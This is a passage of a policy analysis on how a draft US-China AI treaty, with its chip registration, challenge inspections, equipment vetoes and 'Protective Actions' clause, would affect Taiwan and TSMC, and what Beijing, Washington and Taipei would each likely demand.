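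MIRI imagines the two governments reaching its agreement in stages. They would start with joint commitments on how to use AI, then set up secure channels and exchange information, and later negotiate verifiable limits. The September channel and the November understanding resemble parts of the first two stages. But MIRI also expects both countries to begin tracking chips in the first stage, and neither government has announced that as part of the dialogue.

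The United States and China still compete over chips. Yam News reported in October that the September summit had neither produced common AI standards nor loosened controls on advanced semiconductors. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open after Shenzhen. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, but that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own.

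Trump and Xi discussed Taiwan in Shenzhen, but Xinhua's account does not connect Taiwan with AI. Xi told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's government had said a few hours earlier that the island was not the focus of the talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

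A channel for reporting incidents or an exchange of testing methods would pose little risk to Taiwan. The risk would grow if the dialogue turned to counting or limiting chips, because two governments that do not recognize Taiwan would then be negotiating over its largest company. Taipei would need to raise its conditions with Washington before that happened.

### What Beijing would claim, and whether it would trust Washington

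Beijing could claim that its ratification covered Taiwan, and many governments would not object, but the draft would then make China responsible for compliance there. China would have 120 days to register every large chip cluster in Taiwan, and 24 hours to arrange access if the Executive Council called for a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspect site) in Hsinchu. It could do neither, so it would soon be in breach.

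Beijing would probably want to keep its claim to Taiwan without taking on the duties that come with it. It could declare that Taiwan is part of China and that the technical body would make "practical arrangements" for the island. The United States could reply that it took no position on the first point and accepted the second. The two governments have long used this kind of wording, and inspectors could work under it.

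The draft would also give Beijing power over TSMC through its veto on chipmaking equipment. China could refuse to approve any lithography machines for Taiwan while approving them for its own foundry, SMIC, though the United States could block SMIC's machines in return. Either veto could stop new plants for years, and TSMC would lose more because it buys far more of the newest machines. To prevent this, the agreement could give plants that pass inspection a standing right to buy replacement machines and spare parts. The Council could suspend that right only by consensus.

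Beijing has little reason to trust American control of TSMC. BIS announced its latest restrictions on Chinese companies three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions would strain the US-China truce.

China might still accept a US role if it could check the results itself. Inspectors from a neutral agency could count processors in Taiwan, and China could compare the totals with the American register of data centers. A production cap would also appeal to China, because American companies buy most of TSMC's AI processors and would lose the most. But the same cap would apply to SMIC while China is trying to expand its own chip production.

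### What Washington and Taipei would want

Washington would be reluctant to give up control that it now exercises alone. Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A cap on TSMC's output would hold those laboratories back, so Washington would accept one only if it feared unchecked AI development more than it valued the lead. In that case it would probably prefer to keep US export rules and let inspectors confirm that TSMC was following them.

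The United States already uses a label for Taiwan that avoids the question of its status. The State Department lists Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant" in Pax Silica, its group for AI supply chains, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). The group's declaration has 25 signatories. Taiwan did not sign it, but supported its principles in a separate joint statement with the United States in January 2026. An AI agreement could copy this form if its joint statement created binding duties and Beijing would tolerate the label.

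Taipei would give up a good deal of freedom and could ask for a lot in return. It already uses chips to win diplomatic support. At a trade show in September, it presented itself as a reliable supplier and signalled that it would share the benefits of its industry with like-minded partners, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). Under an agreement, Taipei would presumably want guaranteed access to machines and customers, a say in decisions about its plants, and a statement that the agreement did not affect its status.

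Taipei would also want to keep Chinese officials out. Under the draft, a Taiwanese university that trained a model on 32 H100s for a week would need written approval from a Chinese inspector on the premises, which Taipei could not accept. It might prefer a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. That version has a 15-member council that takes most decisions by majority vote, so China alone could not block an arrangement with Taiwan. It also bars the agency from sharing details of lawful training runs.

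Security would matter more to Taipei than any of this. Article XII of the November draft allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor if it has credible evidence that the actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. As a last resort, these can include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Other parties promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. Beijing could accuse TSMC of hiding processors for a secret American project, then sabotage a plant in Hsinchu.

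The article forbids parties from using such actions as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. But the Executive Council would judge whether an attack was justified, and China could presumably block a finding against itself. Taipei would have good reason to insist that no party act against an inspected plant unless the whole Council agrees first.

Taipei might also ask for American weapons. Trump was holding back $11 billion in arms for Taiwan when he met Xi in May, according to the newsletter *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026). If buyers learned to manage with fewer chips, a production cap could also weaken the protection Taiwan hopes to get from other countries' need for them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Washington should use its dependence on Taiwan's supply chain to make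 a business case, in Beijing as well as at home, for keeping the island stable.

Finally, Taipei would need to know how the Council would divide a cap among plants. If the Council cut TSMC's total output by 20 percent but let its Arizona plants run at full capacity, the plants in Taiwan would bear the whole cut. Washington would be tempted to propose this because it wants more production at home, and Beijing might not object. Taiwan could protect itself by asking for the same percentage cut at every leading-edge plant, including those in Arizona and mainland China.
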